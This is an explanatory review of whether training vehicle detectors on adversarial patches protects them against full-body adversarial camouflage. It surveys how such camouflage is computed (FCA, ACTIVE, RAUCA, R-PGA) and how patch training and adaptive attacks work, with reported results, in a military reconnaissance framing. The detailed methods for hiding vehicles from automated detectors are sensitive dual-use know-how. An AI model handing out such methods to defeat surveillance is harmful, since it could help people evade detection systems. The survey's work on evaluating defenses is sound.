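# Whether patch-based adversarial training protects against full-body adversarial camouflage on vehicles

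## Detectors, patches, camouflage and adversarial training

An object detector is a model that draws a box around each object in an image and gives it a class, such as "car", and a confidence score. A computed pattern on the object can make the detector fail. An adversarial patch is a flat, printed pattern of this kind that covers a small part of the object. Full-body camouflage covers nearly all of a vehicle's painted surface and has to work from many viewpoints. Researchers have designed most of their defenses for patches, and some of these defenses train the detector on images that contain patches. On the evidence so far, detectors trained this way mostly fail to find vehicles in full-body camouflage, although the closest test, by Li, Zhu and colleagues in *PBCAT* (2025), used people in patterned clothing, not vehicles.

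Armed forces that use drones and sensors to detect vehicles automatically need to know whether patch-based training protects against full-body camouflage before they rely on it, because an opponent can paint the whole vehicle. Military researchers already study such camouflage. In *FCA*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2021) computed a pattern for an entire car, and seven of the eight researchers worked at the Chinese Academy of Military Science. *VFACamou* (2026) addresses drone reconnaissance directly, though for clothing on people.

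### What a detector outputs

*You Only Look Once* (2015) started the widely used YOLO family of detectors. Its detector divides an image into a grid, and each grid cell predicts a few boxes. Each box has five numbers: two for its centre, two for its width and height, and one for confidence. The confidence should equal the probability that the box contains an object, multiplied by the intersection over union of the predicted and true boxes, which is the area they share divided by the area they cover together. Each cell also predicts a probability for every class, assuming an object is there. A box's score for "car" is its confidence multiplied by its cell's probability for "car".

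Suppose the best box on our car has a confidence of 0.90 and a car probability of 0.95 (the figures are invented), which gives a score of 0.855. If the operator has set the cutoff at 0.40, the software reports a car. If a pattern painted on the car then lowers the confidence to 0.30, the score drops to 0.285 and the software discards the box, even though the car is in plain view and the box may still fit it well.

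To hide a car from the detector, the pattern has to keep the score of every candidate box covering the car below the cutoff. YOLOv2, a later version of YOLO, uses a grid 32 times coarser than the image and predicts five boxes per cell, so an image 416 pixels on a side yields 845 candidate boxes, several of which will cover the car.

Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, attacked the YOLOv2 detector with a printed square patch about 40 cm across, held in front of a person. They kept the detector's weights fixed and started the patch from random pixels. They pasted it onto every person the detector found in a set of photographs, randomly varying its angle, size, brightness and contrast. They then used backpropagation to find how each patch pixel affected the highest object score left in the image, changed the pixels to lower that score, and repeated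 the process many times. Two further loss terms kept the colours printable and the transitions between them smooth.

With the patch, the detector still reported 26.46% of the people at a cutoff of 0.4. With a square of random noise in the same place, it reported 87.14%, so covering part of the body explains little of the drop. The figure without any patch was 100% by construction, because the detector's own output on the clean images served as the correct answer. Lowering only the class score was much less effective, with 77.58% of the people still reported. In one run that minimised the object and class scores together, the patch came to resemble a teddy bear, and the detector tended to report one.

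### Patches and full-body camouflage

*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) sorts attacks by how much of an object's surface they alter, from barely visible noise through local patches to the object's whole appearance. Patches cover a relatively small area. In one test by Li and colleagues, the patch took up 1% to 5% of the box around the object. Patches are effective because the attacker can make strong changes within that area.

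The full-body camouflage of Wang and colleagues covers the car except for its glass, tires and lights, so some part of it faces the camera from every side. They treat the pattern as the texture of a three-dimensional model, so it bends with the hood and the roof, and they optimise it over many views. A flat patch looks narrower as the camera moves round the car, and a patch on the front cannot be seen from behind. For this reason, *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes flat patches as highly prone to fail when the viewpoint changes, and *R-PGA* (2026) credits camouflage with greater practical value.

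Both of those works come from researchers who were proposing new camouflage attacks and so had some interest in the comparison coming out this way. Wang and colleagues offer a partial check. They took an earlier attack that painted only the roof, hood and doors, and rebuilt it to cover the full car. On the same simulated images, the share in which the detector YOLOv5 correctly found the car fell from 72.58% to 60.52%, and three other detectors also did worse. Coverage therefore seems to matter on its own, though this test compares partial with full paint, not a single patch with full paint.

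The distinction between patches and camouflage is not always clear. Some attackers compute one flat tile and repeat it until it covers the vehicle. Wang and colleagues regard this as essentially patch optimisation, however much of the vehicle the tiles cover.

Adversarial texture is a broader term for any computed pattern spread over an object's surface, including clothing and vehicles. Much of the research on defenses uses clothing, which folds and moves with the body, whereas a car is rigid and has large smooth panels. Detectors presumably also rely on different cues to recognize people and vehicles. Results on clothed people are therefore evidence about large patterns in general, but only indirect evidence about vehicles.

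### Adversarial training

Adversarial training means training a model on inputs altered to make it fail, and recomputing the alterations as the model changes. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as one optimisation problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L\big(f_{\theta}(x+\delta),\; y\big)\Big]$$

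Here $x$ is an image and $y$ is its correct answer, which for a detector means the true boxes and classes. The model with weights $\theta$ is written $f_{\theta}$. $\delta$ is an alteration added to the image, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of alterations the attacker may use. The loss $L$ is a number that grows as the model's output departs from $y$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the images the model may be given, with their answers. The inner maximization searches for the allowed alteration that most harms the current model, and the outer minimization searches for weights that keep the resulting loss low on average.

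Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it by projected gradient descent. They repeatedly change the alteration by a small step that raises the loss, moving it back into $\mathcal{S}$ if it has left. They then update the weights and search again, since an alteration that raised the loss under the old weights may barely raise it under the new ones.

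They tested image classifiers, which give one label to a whole image, and took $\mathcal{S}$ to be global noise that changes no pixel by more than a small fixed amount. Under the strongest attacks in their tests, a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes (the CIFAR10 set) kept 46% accuracy, and one that classifies handwritten digits kept more than 89%. These networks needed considerably more capacity than ordinary classification requires.

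Patches and camouflage correspond to different choices of $\mathcal{S}$. If the loss is small for every alteration in $\mathcal{S}$, then no alteration in $\mathcal{S}$ will fool the model, but this guarantee doesn't extend to alterations outside $\mathcal{S}$. Patch-based adversarial training confines the alteration to a patch-shaped region. A full-body camouflage changes nearly every visible pixel of the vehicle's bodywork, most of them outside any such region, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. The detector might still resist camouflage if training on patches makes it more robust in general, but only experiments can show whether it does.

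*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) states that adversarial training does not transfer across threat models, which are sets of assumptions about what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Li and colleagues make the weaker claim that it often gives disappointing results against threats absent from training. The obvious alternative is to include the camouflage itself in the training set, as rendered-camouflage training does with images of three-dimensional vehicles that carry adversarial textures.

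### What the attacker knows

A white-box attack uses full access to the target model's weights. Without that access, an attacker can compute the pattern on another model and use it unchanged on the target, which Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, call a black-box transfer attack. Liu and colleagues report that camouflage often loses much of its effect on models not used to compute it. So when a patch-trained detector in a defense paper withstands camouflage computed on an ordinary detector, the training may have protected it, or the pattern may just have transferred badly.

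Testing with an adaptive attack removes most of that doubt. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defense is completely specified, using knowledge of how the defense works. A careful test usually uses an attack that is also white-box, meaning that the attacker has access to the model's internals.

Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, describe a defense that looks for areas where pixel values change sharply, as they do in many patches, and smooths them out. An attacker who knows this adds a smoothness term to the optimisation and gets a patch that the defense more easily overlooks. The original test, which used ordinary patches, would not have revealed this weakness. To expose such weaknesses, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial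 Robustness*, ask defenders to assume that the attacker knows the whole mechanism, a rule that security engineers call Kerckhoffs' principle. They consider tests against non-adaptive attacks to be of very limited use.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defenses from leading machine-learning conferences, even though the defenders had already tried adaptive attacks of their own. Surviving an adaptive attack therefore shows little unless the attack was a serious one. Zheng and colleagues found that adaptive attacks also substantially bypassed existing patch defenses, with some exceptions. One exception, PAD, held up in their test partly because its gradients, the signals an attacker follows to improve a pattern, are hard to optimise against. This makes the result less convincing, because Carlini and colleagues warn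 that a defense can spoil the gradients without eliminating the damaging patterns, which an attacker with a better search method could still find.

Adversarial training is easier to test with adaptive attacks because it leaves the detector's gradients accessible. The attacker only needs to rerun the usual optimisation on the new weights, which is how Li and colleagues tested their detector. The question about vehicles could be answered directly in the same way, by training a detector on patches and then computing a full-body camouflage for a car against that detector.

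### Measuring the damage

Researchers report the outcome in several ways, and the choice can change which detector looks better. For example, suppose a detector is tested on ten photographs, each showing one car. Before the cars are painted, it finds nine of them and also mistakes a shed for a car, with a lower score than any of the nine. After painting, it finds only four of those nine, and the shed now scores higher than the lowest-scoring of the four.

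| Measure | Unpainted | Painted |
|---|---|---|
| Cars found | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Miss rate | 10% | 60% |
| AP50 | 90% | 38% |
| Attack success rate, among cars found before | – | 5 of 9, or 56% |

The miss rate is the share of real objects that the detector fails to report. AP50, average precision at an overlap of 0.5, also accounts for false alarms. It is calculated from the boxes ranked by score. The precision at each car found is the share of boxes up to that point in the ranking that are correct. In its simplest form, AP50 is the sum of these precisions divided by the number of real cars. Before painting, the precision is 1 at all nine cars found, so AP50 is 9/10. After painting, the precision is 1 at the first three cars found and 4/5 at the fourth, because the false alarm on the shed ranks above it, so AP50 is 3.8/10.

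The "50" in AP50 means that a box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least 0.5, according to the table of measures in *Comparative analysis of deep learning image detection algorithms*. *PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024), a simulator benchmark of physical attacks, mistakenly describes the 0.5 as a confidence threshold. AP50 depends on the ranking of the boxes, so it stays the same if every confidence score falls by half, but an operator with a fixed confidence cutoff may then miss most of the cars.

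Papers define attack success rate differently. Wang and colleagues count only vehicles that the detector found before painting, which gives 5/9, or 56%, here. Lian and colleagues take one minus the ratio of the attacked score to the clean score, which also gives 56% when the score is the share of cars found, but 58% when it is AP50. Counting every painted car that the detector missed gives 60%, but this includes a car that it had also missed before painting. Carlini and colleagues note that papers on adversarial examples differ on whether the model must get the clean input right before a failure counts.

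The gap is larger with a weak detector. Wang and colleagues also photographed a toy car 144 times, and the SSD detector correctly found it in only 78.47% of the pictures before they applied camouflage. With their camouflage on, the figure was 29.17%. The camouflage's success rate is 71% if every detection failure counts as a success, and 63% if it is measured as the drop relative to the score without camouflage.

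Dividing by the clean score can also make a defended detector look better than an ordinary one even when it finds fewer painted vehicles, because adversarial training tends to reduce accuracy on clean images (slightly, in the case of Li and colleagues). Suppose an ordinary detector finds nine of ten vehicles unpainted and six of ten painted, while a defended detector finds five and four. The defended detector has the lower attack success rate, 20% against 33%, but it misses six of the ten painted vehicles and the ordinary one misses four.

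## How a full-body vehicle camouflage is computed

Researchers compute a full-body camouflage with much the same step-by-step search that Thys and colleagues used for their printed patch. They can paste a patch directly onto a photograph, but they first have to wrap a camouflage around the vehicle's curved body. This requires a three-dimensional model of the vehicle and a renderer, the software that turns the model into an image.

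In each round, the attacker picks a camera position and lighting, renders the painted car, pastes it into a background scene and runs the detector on the image. Backpropagation through the detector shows how each pixel affected the detector's score. If the renderer is differentiable, the attacker can continue backpropagation through it to find how each point of paint affected the score. The attacker then changes the texture slightly and repeats the process from other camera positions. For their attack FCA, Wang and colleagues used 12,500 images from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator built on a game engine.

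### Averaging over views

A pattern tuned to one camera position often stops working when the camera moves. To prevent this, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, optimised the average result over a range of random changes to the image, a method they called expectation over transformation. For solid objects, they rendered the object from new random camera positions at every optimisation step. They 3D-printed a turtle with a texture computed this way, and an image classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs taken from many viewpoints and a turtle in 2.

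To hide a vehicle, the attacker solves a problem of this form:

$$\min_{T}\; \mathbb{E}_{c\sim\mathcal{C}}\Big[\,s\Big(f_{\theta}\big(m_c\odot R(T,c)+(1-m_c)\odot B_c\big)\Big)\Big]$$

The attacker changes only the texture $T$, and the weights $\theta$ of the detector $f_\theta$ stay fixed. Each $c$ is one viewing situation, which in *R-PGA* consists of the camera's pitch (how far it looks down on the car), azimuth (its direction around the car) and distance, plus the lighting. $\mathcal{C}$ is the range of situations the attacker prepares for, with a probability for each.

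$R(T,c)$ is the rendered picture of the painted car in situation $c$, and $B_c$ is the background scene. The mask $m_c$ is 1 on the car's pixels and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, so the sum places the car in the scene. The function $s$ returns the score the attacker wants to lower, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages it over situations. Without varied backgrounds, the pattern might work only in front of one particular street.

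The attacker can't render every situation, so they estimate the average from a small random batch at each step. Athalye and colleagues used batches of 40 views. Because new views took a lot of computation, they reused up to 80% of each batch in the next.

For a fixed camera, we can model a simple renderer as $Mx+b$, where $x$ is the texture written as a list of colours, $M$ is a matrix that records which texture points each image pixel shows, and $b$ is the background. The attacker can get the gradient with respect to the texture directly from $M$, but has to compute a new $M$ for every camera position.

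### From CAMOU to RAUCA

The photo-realistic simulators that early researchers used gave no gradients. *CAMOU* (Zhang et al., 2019) therefore trained a neural network to imitate both how the simulator painted the vehicle and how the detector then scored it. It searched for a camouflage that lowered the imitated score, alternating between improving the imitation and improving the camouflage. The paper reported that the result hid the vehicle in many test cases and also worked on other vehicles and detectors. However, the search can go wrong wherever the imitation is inaccurate. *Physical Adversarial Attack on Vehicle Detector in the Carla Simulator* (2020) instead used a discrete search, which needs no gradients, to find a mosaic tile that was enlarged and repeated over the car. This kind of trial and error gets slow when the pattern has many colours to set.

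With FCA, Wang and colleagues replaced the simulator's renderer with a differentiable one and optimised the texture of the whole body directly. They jointly lowered the overlap of the predicted box with the true one, the confidence that the box held an object, and the probability of "car". But their renderer used its own simple light, and the car in their composite images didn't pick up the shadows and reflections of the scene around it. *ACTIVE* (Suryanto, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports that YOLOv3's AP50 on the FCA texture was 92% in the full simulator, against 52% in FCA's own renderer, and attributes the difference to reflections on the metallic paint, which hid much of the pattern.

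ACTIVE, an attack by Suryanto and colleagues, also aimed to make one texture fit different vehicles. They optimised the texture on five car models at once and tested it on five others. They trained a network to reproduce the simulator's lighting. The network learned from cars in nine plain colours how a scene brightens, darkens and tints a surface, and could then apply the same effects to any pattern.

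They tested their two additions, separately and together, against YOLOv3. AP50 was 93% for an unpainted car and averaged 59% for a camouflage computed without either addition. A better way of projecting the pattern onto the car lowered the average to 46%, random changes of brightness, contrast, scale and position in the finished images lowered it to 41%, and both together lowered it to 24%. These averages cover five versions of the loss function. The choice of loss made a difference of only about six points, so the projection and the random changes seem to have mattered much more.

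Which score the attack lowers affects what counts as hiding the car. Suryanto and colleagues lowered the highest score over all classes, because a detector that no longer labels a car as a car may still label it as a truck. AP50 for the class "car" counts that as a miss, but the truck label would presumably still alert an operator looking for any vehicle.

*RAUCA* (Zhou, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) added varied weather to the training images, using 16 combinations of sun height and fog density. It also introduced a renderer that combines an accurate mapping of the texture with a network that adds the scene's light and fog to the car. Training on varied weather strengthened the attack only with this new renderer, lowering AP50 from 42% to 30%. With the old renderer, it slightly weakened the attack, and AP50 rose from 60% to 64%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the old renderer put a clearly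 lit car into a foggy street, and that these unrealistic images misdirected the optimisation.

*Toward Robust and Accurate Adversarial Camouflage Generation against Vehicle Detectors* (2024) extended the attack. It repaired a fault that had left parts of the texture as random noise and improved the training images, mainly with more varied cameras and light. The new images strengthened the attack more than the repair did. With everything else in place, they lowered average AP50 over six detectors from about 17% to 8.2%, while the repair lowered it only from 9.1% to 8.2%.

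The table gives a headline result for each attack. The figures for CAMOU come from Suryanto and colleagues, who rebuilt it for their comparison, and the rest come from the papers that proposed the attacks.

| Attack | Tested on | Measure | Unpainted | Camouflaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAMOU, rebuilt | YOLOv3 | AP50 | 90.7% | 59.2% |
| FCA | YOLOv5 | Share of images with the car correctly found | 92.1% | 32.1% |
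| ACTIVE, on new car models | YOLOv3 | AP50 | 86.0% | 22.6% |
| RAUCA | YOLOv3 | AP50 | 70.0% | 30.4% |
| RAUCA, extended, in new weather | Average of six detectors | AP50 | 72.9% | 8.4% |

The last column does not give a reliable ranking of the attacks, because the tests used different scenes, and even an unpainted car was harder to detect in Zhou and colleagues' night and fog. On RAUCA's test images, the ACTIVE texture left AP50 at 43.9%, compared with 30.4% for RAUCA, although ACTIVE's figure in the table is lower (22.6%). The CAMOU figure also needs caution, because an ordinary camouflage pattern that was not computed against any detector did almost as well in the same test (60.3%).

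### Ways of putting a pattern on a body

Texture is the most common target of attacks that use differentiable rendering. *RenderBender* (Hull, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of these attacks, counted 15 works that altered texture, 7 that altered shape and 2 that altered lighting. Texture attacks on vehicles differ in how they map the flat image being optimised onto the vehicle's surface, and each method involves a trade-off.

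A UV map unfolds the surface of the three-dimensional car model into a flat image with axes U and V, so that each point of the image corresponds to one place on the body. FCA and RAUCA both work with such maps. The attacker can put one pattern on the hood and another on a door, and knows exactly where each will appear. But the map fits only the model it was made from, so a different car needs a new computation.

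UV maps also caused the fault that Zhou and colleagues repaired. The renderer they started from first copied colours from the map into a small block of colour values for each facet of the car's surface. For each value, it looked up the nearest points on the map, so any map point that was never among the nearest had no effect on the image. Such a point received no gradient and kept its random starting colour. Zhou and colleagues reversed the direction of the copying, making each map point contribute to the nearby values, so that every point had some effect.

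A repeated tile can cover a vehicle of any shape, so it does not depend on one car. When Suryanto and colleagues rebuilt the earlier tile attacks, they used tiles of 16 by 16 colours, which leaves only 768 numbers to choose (three per colour). A tile gives less control over the design, because the hood and the doors have to carry the same motif. A simple projection also stretches or misplaces the motif on curved panels, so the pattern on the finished car may differ from the one tested during optimisation.

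ACTIVE reduces the distortion by projecting the tile from the side, the front and above. Each point on the surface takes its pattern from the projection it faces most squarely, so the roof is patterned from above and the doors from the side. The method needs only the shape of the surface, which it gets from a depth image, so it works on any vehicle. The pattern is still a repeated tile, however, and the copies may not land in exactly the same places on the finished vehicle as during optimisation. Suryanto and colleagues allowed for this by shifting and rescaling the tile at random during optimisation, which adds one more transformation to the average. Zhou and colleagues regard the remaining mismatch as one reason why RAUCA, which uses a UV map, did better. That is plausible, but ACTIVE's texture was also optimised without RAUCA's fog and darkness, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect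 of the mapping.

### Relightable Gaussian splatting in R-PGA

*R-PGA* (March 2026) targets two weaknesses in these attacks. Simulated cars and lighting differ from real ones, and the objective averages the loss over viewing directions, so it can be low even if the camouflage fails badly from a few of them.

To deal with the first, it builds the car with 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents an object as many soft-edged ellipsoids. Each ellipsoid has a position, a size along each of three axes, an orientation, an opacity and a colour. To draw the object, the software projects every ellipsoid onto the image as a blurred spot and blends the spots according to their depth and opacity. Because every step is differentiable, the software can start from photographs of a car taken from several sides and adjust the ellipsoids until its drawings match the photographs. An attacker could model a particular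 real vehicle this way without a ready-made model from a simulator.

In ordinary Gaussian splatting, an ellipsoid's colour can change with the viewing direction, which helps to reproduce highlights. This lets the optimiser give the same spot on the door one colour for the front camera and another for the rear camera. The attack then performs very well in simulation, but no single coat of paint could reproduce it. An earlier version of the attack had this problem.

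The relightable version stores the surface material separately from the light falling on it. Each ellipsoid has a base colour, a roughness, a value for how metallic it is and the direction its surface faces. The software calculates the visible colour from these properties and a map of the surrounding light. The attack changes only the base colour, which is the same from every angle, and can swap the light map to prepare the camouflage for other lighting. A second network, trained on 21,600 pairs of simulated images, adjusts the background to the new light.

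The second weakness is in the choice of views. R-PGA plots where three earlier attacks failed and finds that the failures cluster around similar camera positions. It attributes this to the car's shape and uncamouflaged parts, which make some views naturally resistant to attack. Ordinary averaging gives these views no extra weight, and the easier views dominate the early stages of the search.

R-PGA therefore divides the viewing situations into bins and keeps a difficulty score for each, a running average of the loss there. It then draws difficult bins more often, with probability proportional to $e^{s_i/\kappa}$, where $s_i$ is the score of bin $i$ and $\kappa$ is a constant that the researchers set to 1. If two bins had scores of 0.9 and 0.1, for instance, the harder one would come up 69% of the time. The researchers show that sampling in this way amounts to minimising

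$$\kappa\,\log\sum_i e^{L_i/\kappa},$$

where $L_i$ is the current loss in bin $i$. This quantity is never smaller than the largest loss, so pushing it down also limits the worst case. The proof assumes that the difficulty scores equal the current losses. In practice they lag behind, so the equivalence is only approximate.

The camouflage was tested in CARLA on 4,320 images, covering six kinds of weather, four distances, ten pitch angles from level to straight down, and viewpoints every 20° around the car. Averaged over six detectors, AP50 fell from 61.3% for the unpainted car to 6.8%, compared with 13.3% for the extended RAUCA, the best earlier attack tested. AP50 fell to 2.3% on YOLOv3, the detector used to compute the camouflage, and to 25.2% on the most resistant of the other five.

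*R-PGA* gives its results for individual viewing angles in charts, without tabulated values, and reports that its attack performs best overall across both pitch and azimuth. Its plot of the loss over the two angles is lower and flatter than those of the other attacks, meaning that fewer directions stand out as failures. But each point on that plot is an average over weather, distance and all six detectors, so the plot would barely show it if one detector still found the car reliably from a certain angle in certain weather.

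Tests with parts of the method removed suggest that mining hard views contributed less to the improvement than the relightable car model or the adjusted backgrounds did. Average AP50 was 9.7% without the mining, 10.7% without the adjusted backgrounds, and 12.6% without the relightable model.

Two results show a weaker attack than the 6.8% does. DINO and GLIP, which R-PGA classes as vision foundation models, kept an AP50 of 74% and 67% against the same camouflage, compared with 90% and 94% on the unpainted car. A detector with an AP50 of 74% still finds most of the cars, although the paper takes these results as evidence that the attack compromises even advanced systems. R-PGA computed the pattern on YOLOv3 and then tested it on the other detectors, so the results don't show how well a pattern computed against DINO would work. On a 1:24 model car with printed stickers, YOLOv3's own AP50 fell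 from 91% to only 28%.

### One texture for every view

Attackers also average over transformations when they compute patches, as Thys and colleagues did. But each image showed nearly the whole patch, and the transformations mostly distorted the same flat image. With a full-body camouflage, each view of the car shows a different part of the texture, and most parts appear in several views.

This makes the views constrain one another. For example, slightly darkening a spot on the front corner of the car might lower the detector's score by 0.02 in the front view but raise it by 0.03 in the side view (the figures are invented). If both views count equally, the optimiser will lighten the spot, even though this raises the score in the front view. With a UV map, such conflicts arise only where the same part of the body appears in more than one view. A repeated tile puts the same motif on the roof,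 hood and doors, so a change made for one view alters nearly every other view. Several recent attacks try to reduce these conflicts. *R-PGA* describes a 2025 attack that modifies the gradients from different views so that they interfere less, and PhyCamo, also from 2025, aims at robustness across many views.

To make a camouflage work from more views, an attacker usually changes the surface more strongly. Athalye and colleagues found that a wider range of transformations generally needs a larger alteration. By their measure of colour difference, textures for simulated 3D objects differed from the originals about a hundred times as much as altered flat images did. The textures produced the chosen wrong label in 83% of views on average, compared with 96% for the flat images. The two tests used different images and settings, so the factor of a hundred is only a rough guide.

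Attackers can make strong changes to a vehicle's appearance because, as Suryanto and colleagues note, most physical attacks set no limit on how conspicuous the pattern may be. The finished texture is still a compromise between camera positions. The best texture for a single position would work at least as well from that position, but it could fail as soon as the car turned.

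## How training on patches works, and its record against patches

A defender can train a detector on flat patches without a renderer, using ordinary labelled photographs. To turn general adversarial training into patch training, the defender adds a mask $M$, an array the size of the image that is 1 inside the patch and 0 everywhere else. Li and colleagues write the result as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\odot M\|_{\infty}\le\beta} L\big(f_{\theta}(x+\delta\odot M),\; y\big)\Big]$$

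Multiplying by $M$ removes any alteration outside the patch, and $\beta$ is the most any pixel value may change. If $M$ is 1 everywhere and $\beta$ is tiny, the formula describes training on global noise. Patch training uses a small mask and a large $\beta$. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a $\beta$ of 1 allows any colour inside the patch. Li and colleagues used about 0.25 in their main experiments, compared with 0.016 for global noise. In the formula for vehicle camouflage, the mask was 1 on every pixel of the car.

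Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, overwrite the pixels under the patch, as a real sticker would, and let the attacker choose the location as well as the colours:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{M,\,\delta} L\big(f_{\theta}((1-M)\odot x+M\odot\delta),\; y\big)\Big]+\mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(f_{\theta}(x),\; y\big)\Big]$$

The second term is the loss on unaltered images, which helps the model stay accurate when there is no patch. In practice, half of the images in each training batch had patches and the rest were unaltered.

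### One training step

When a training photograph shows one car, the training program first picks a spot for the patch inside the car's bounding box. Li and colleagues pick the spot at random, usually near the centre. If the patch were always at the same point in the box, the detector could learn to locate the box from the patch.

The program then fills the spot with random colours. It searches for a harmful pattern by projected gradient descent, as in other adversarial training, but changes only the pixels inside the patch. Rao and colleagues used 25 rounds of this search during training. After the search, the program updates the weights to lower the loss on the patched photograph and computes a new patch for the next photograph.

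If the program improves the patch $K$ times, each training step takes $K+1$ forward and backward passes through the network, compared with one in ordinary training. In *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches* (Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher, 2021), ordinary training of a classifier of small photographs took about 11 hours on one graphics card, and the paper's patch training with $K=5$ took about two days.

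### Searching for the worst location

The patch's location during training can greatly affect how well the training protects a model. Rao and colleagues trained one traffic-sign classifier with the patch always near the top left corner. It misread 3% of the signs when the test patch was in the same place, but 86% when the attacker put the patch at random positions. Training with randomly placed patches reduced the 86% to 11%. But random placement rarely hits the most damaging positions, so researchers have also tried searching for them.

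The most thorough search would compute a full patch at every possible position and keep the most damaging one, but this is very slow. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, instead slid a plain grey rectangle over the image, found the position where it raised the loss most, and computed the adversarial pattern only there. On sign images 32 pixels wide, moving the rectangle two pixels at a time still takes up to 256 runs of the classifier. A faster version used the gradient to shortlist ten positions and tried only those.

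Rao and colleagues started each patch at a random position. After each change to its colours, they tried shifting it two pixels up, down, left and right, and made the shift that raised the loss most, if any did. This takes five times as many forward passes. On CIFAR10, training on these patches gave an error rate of 45% under their strongest attack, compared with 63% for training on randomly placed patches.

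But it isn't clear from these tests that a defender with a fixed amount of computation should use it to search for better patch locations. When each method was limited to 50 forward passes per attack, random placement left more passes for improving the colours, and the error on CIFAR10 was 36%, against 57% with the four-way search. On traffic signs, a search that tried one random direction at a time, which took less computation than the four-way search, had the lowest error, at 10% against 20% for random placement.

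The search for patch locations takes more computation with detectors, because a street scene or drone image can contain many vehicles and each may carry a patch. The program can improve the colours of all the patches in one backward pass, since backpropagation gives the effect of every pixel separately. It can't test new locations that way, because if it shifted ten patches together and the loss rose, there would be no way to tell which shifts had helped.

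Testing the shifts separately multiplies the work by the number of objects. Li and colleagues calculate that Rao and colleagues' method would need $n\times k\times(1+t)$ passes per training step, for $n$ objects, $k$ rounds of improvement and $t$ candidate positions. With 25 rounds and four candidates, that is 125 passes for one car and 1,250 for ten. This count treats the cars independently. Testing their positions jointly would involve over a million combinations for ten cars with four candidates each. Li and colleagues avoid this by placing patches at random and updating the patches and the weights from the same backward pass, so the number of passes doesn't grow with the number of objects.

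### Results of the early methods

Wu et al. and Rao et al. computed a new pattern for every training image. A printed patch usually has to work in many scenes, and computing such a universal patch from scratch at every training step would take far too long. Metzen et al. therefore kept a stock of patches and improved it throughout training, a method they called meta adversarial training. At each step, they took a patch from the stock, improved it for a few rounds against the current model, and trained the model on the result. They then moved the stored patch part of the way towards the improved one (a quarter in their standard settings) so that the next search could start from a strong pattern.

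Training worked better with a large and varied stock of patches. An earlier method kept only one patch, and the classifier trained with it was right 41% of the time against patches that the attacker had computed starting from random colours. When the attacker started from a piece of a real photograph, accuracy fell to 9%. With a stock of 1,000 patches, accuracy was 56% against the first kind of attack and 55% against the second.

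The table shows the main results of the three methods. The figures are accuracies, except in the last row, which gives mean average precision (average precision averaged over classes, here with a required overlap of only 0.1).

| Method and model | Patch, share of image | Attacked, ordinary training | Attacked, patch training | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, patch training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
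| Rectangular occlusion, US sign classifier | 5% | 25% | 90.5% | 98.7% | 92.5% |
| Location-optimized patches, CIFAR10 classifier | 6.25% | 0% | 54.9% | 90.3% | 91.2% |
| Location-optimized patches, German sign classifier | 6.25% | 1.2% | 89.4% | 97.3% | 97.3% |
| Meta adversarial training, Tiny ImageNet classifier | 14% | 2% | 53% | 55% | 59% |
| Meta adversarial training, traffic-light detector | 0.45% | 9% | 38% | 41% | 41% |

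The gains are large, and only the first method lost much accuracy on clean images. With a faster search, it lost less (95.8% clean accuracy) but gave weaker protection (84% accuracy under attack). The under-attack results in that row come from only 40 stop signs. On the same signs, the best classifier trained on global noise reached only 42.5% under attack, so training on a different kind of alteration helped much less.

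The figures also depend on the strength of the attack. Rao and colleagues trained a CIFAR10 classifier on randomly placed patches. Its error rate was 16% against an attack with 10 rounds of optimisation and 57% against one with 1,000. The table uses their strongest attacks, which combine many random starts.

Wu and colleagues and Rao and colleagues tested only classifiers. Metzen and colleagues trained a detector, a version of YOLOv3 that finds traffic lights, although Li and colleagues describe all three methods as work on classification. The patch never overlapped a light, and most of the damage came from false detections. The ordinary detector's recall, the share of real lights it found, fell only from 47% to 37% under attack. The patch-trained detector's recall was 45% on clean images and 42% under attack. For hidden vehicles, the five-point improvement in recall under attack is more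 relevant than the jump in average precision from 9% to 38%.

### Later training of detectors

Of the later studies, Wang, Lau and colleagues' *ARMOR* (2026) comes closest to the vehicle case. They trained detectors to find cars from a fixed overhead camera, using fewer than 1,000 labelled images. The patches they pasted onto the cars contained random pixels and were not optimised against the detector, so their method is not adversarial training in the strict sense. They also blacked out the background in some training images so that the detector would rely on the cars themselves.

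They then attacked the detector with a single patch design for car roofs, including a version computed with full knowledge of the defense. They report that the detector's confidence stayed above 0.90 on clean images and was up to 0.32 higher under attack than with the best earlier defenses. Tests with printed patches also showed gains. Confidence scores don't directly measure the share of cars missed.

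It is a little surprising that random patches helped at all, because a CIFAR10 classifier that Rao and colleagues trained on random patches still failed on 99.9% of images under attack. Differences between the attacks may explain the different results. Rao and colleagues computed a separate patch for every image and didn't need to print it, whereas the roof patch had to be smooth and printable and to work on every car. Blacking out the background may also have contributed.

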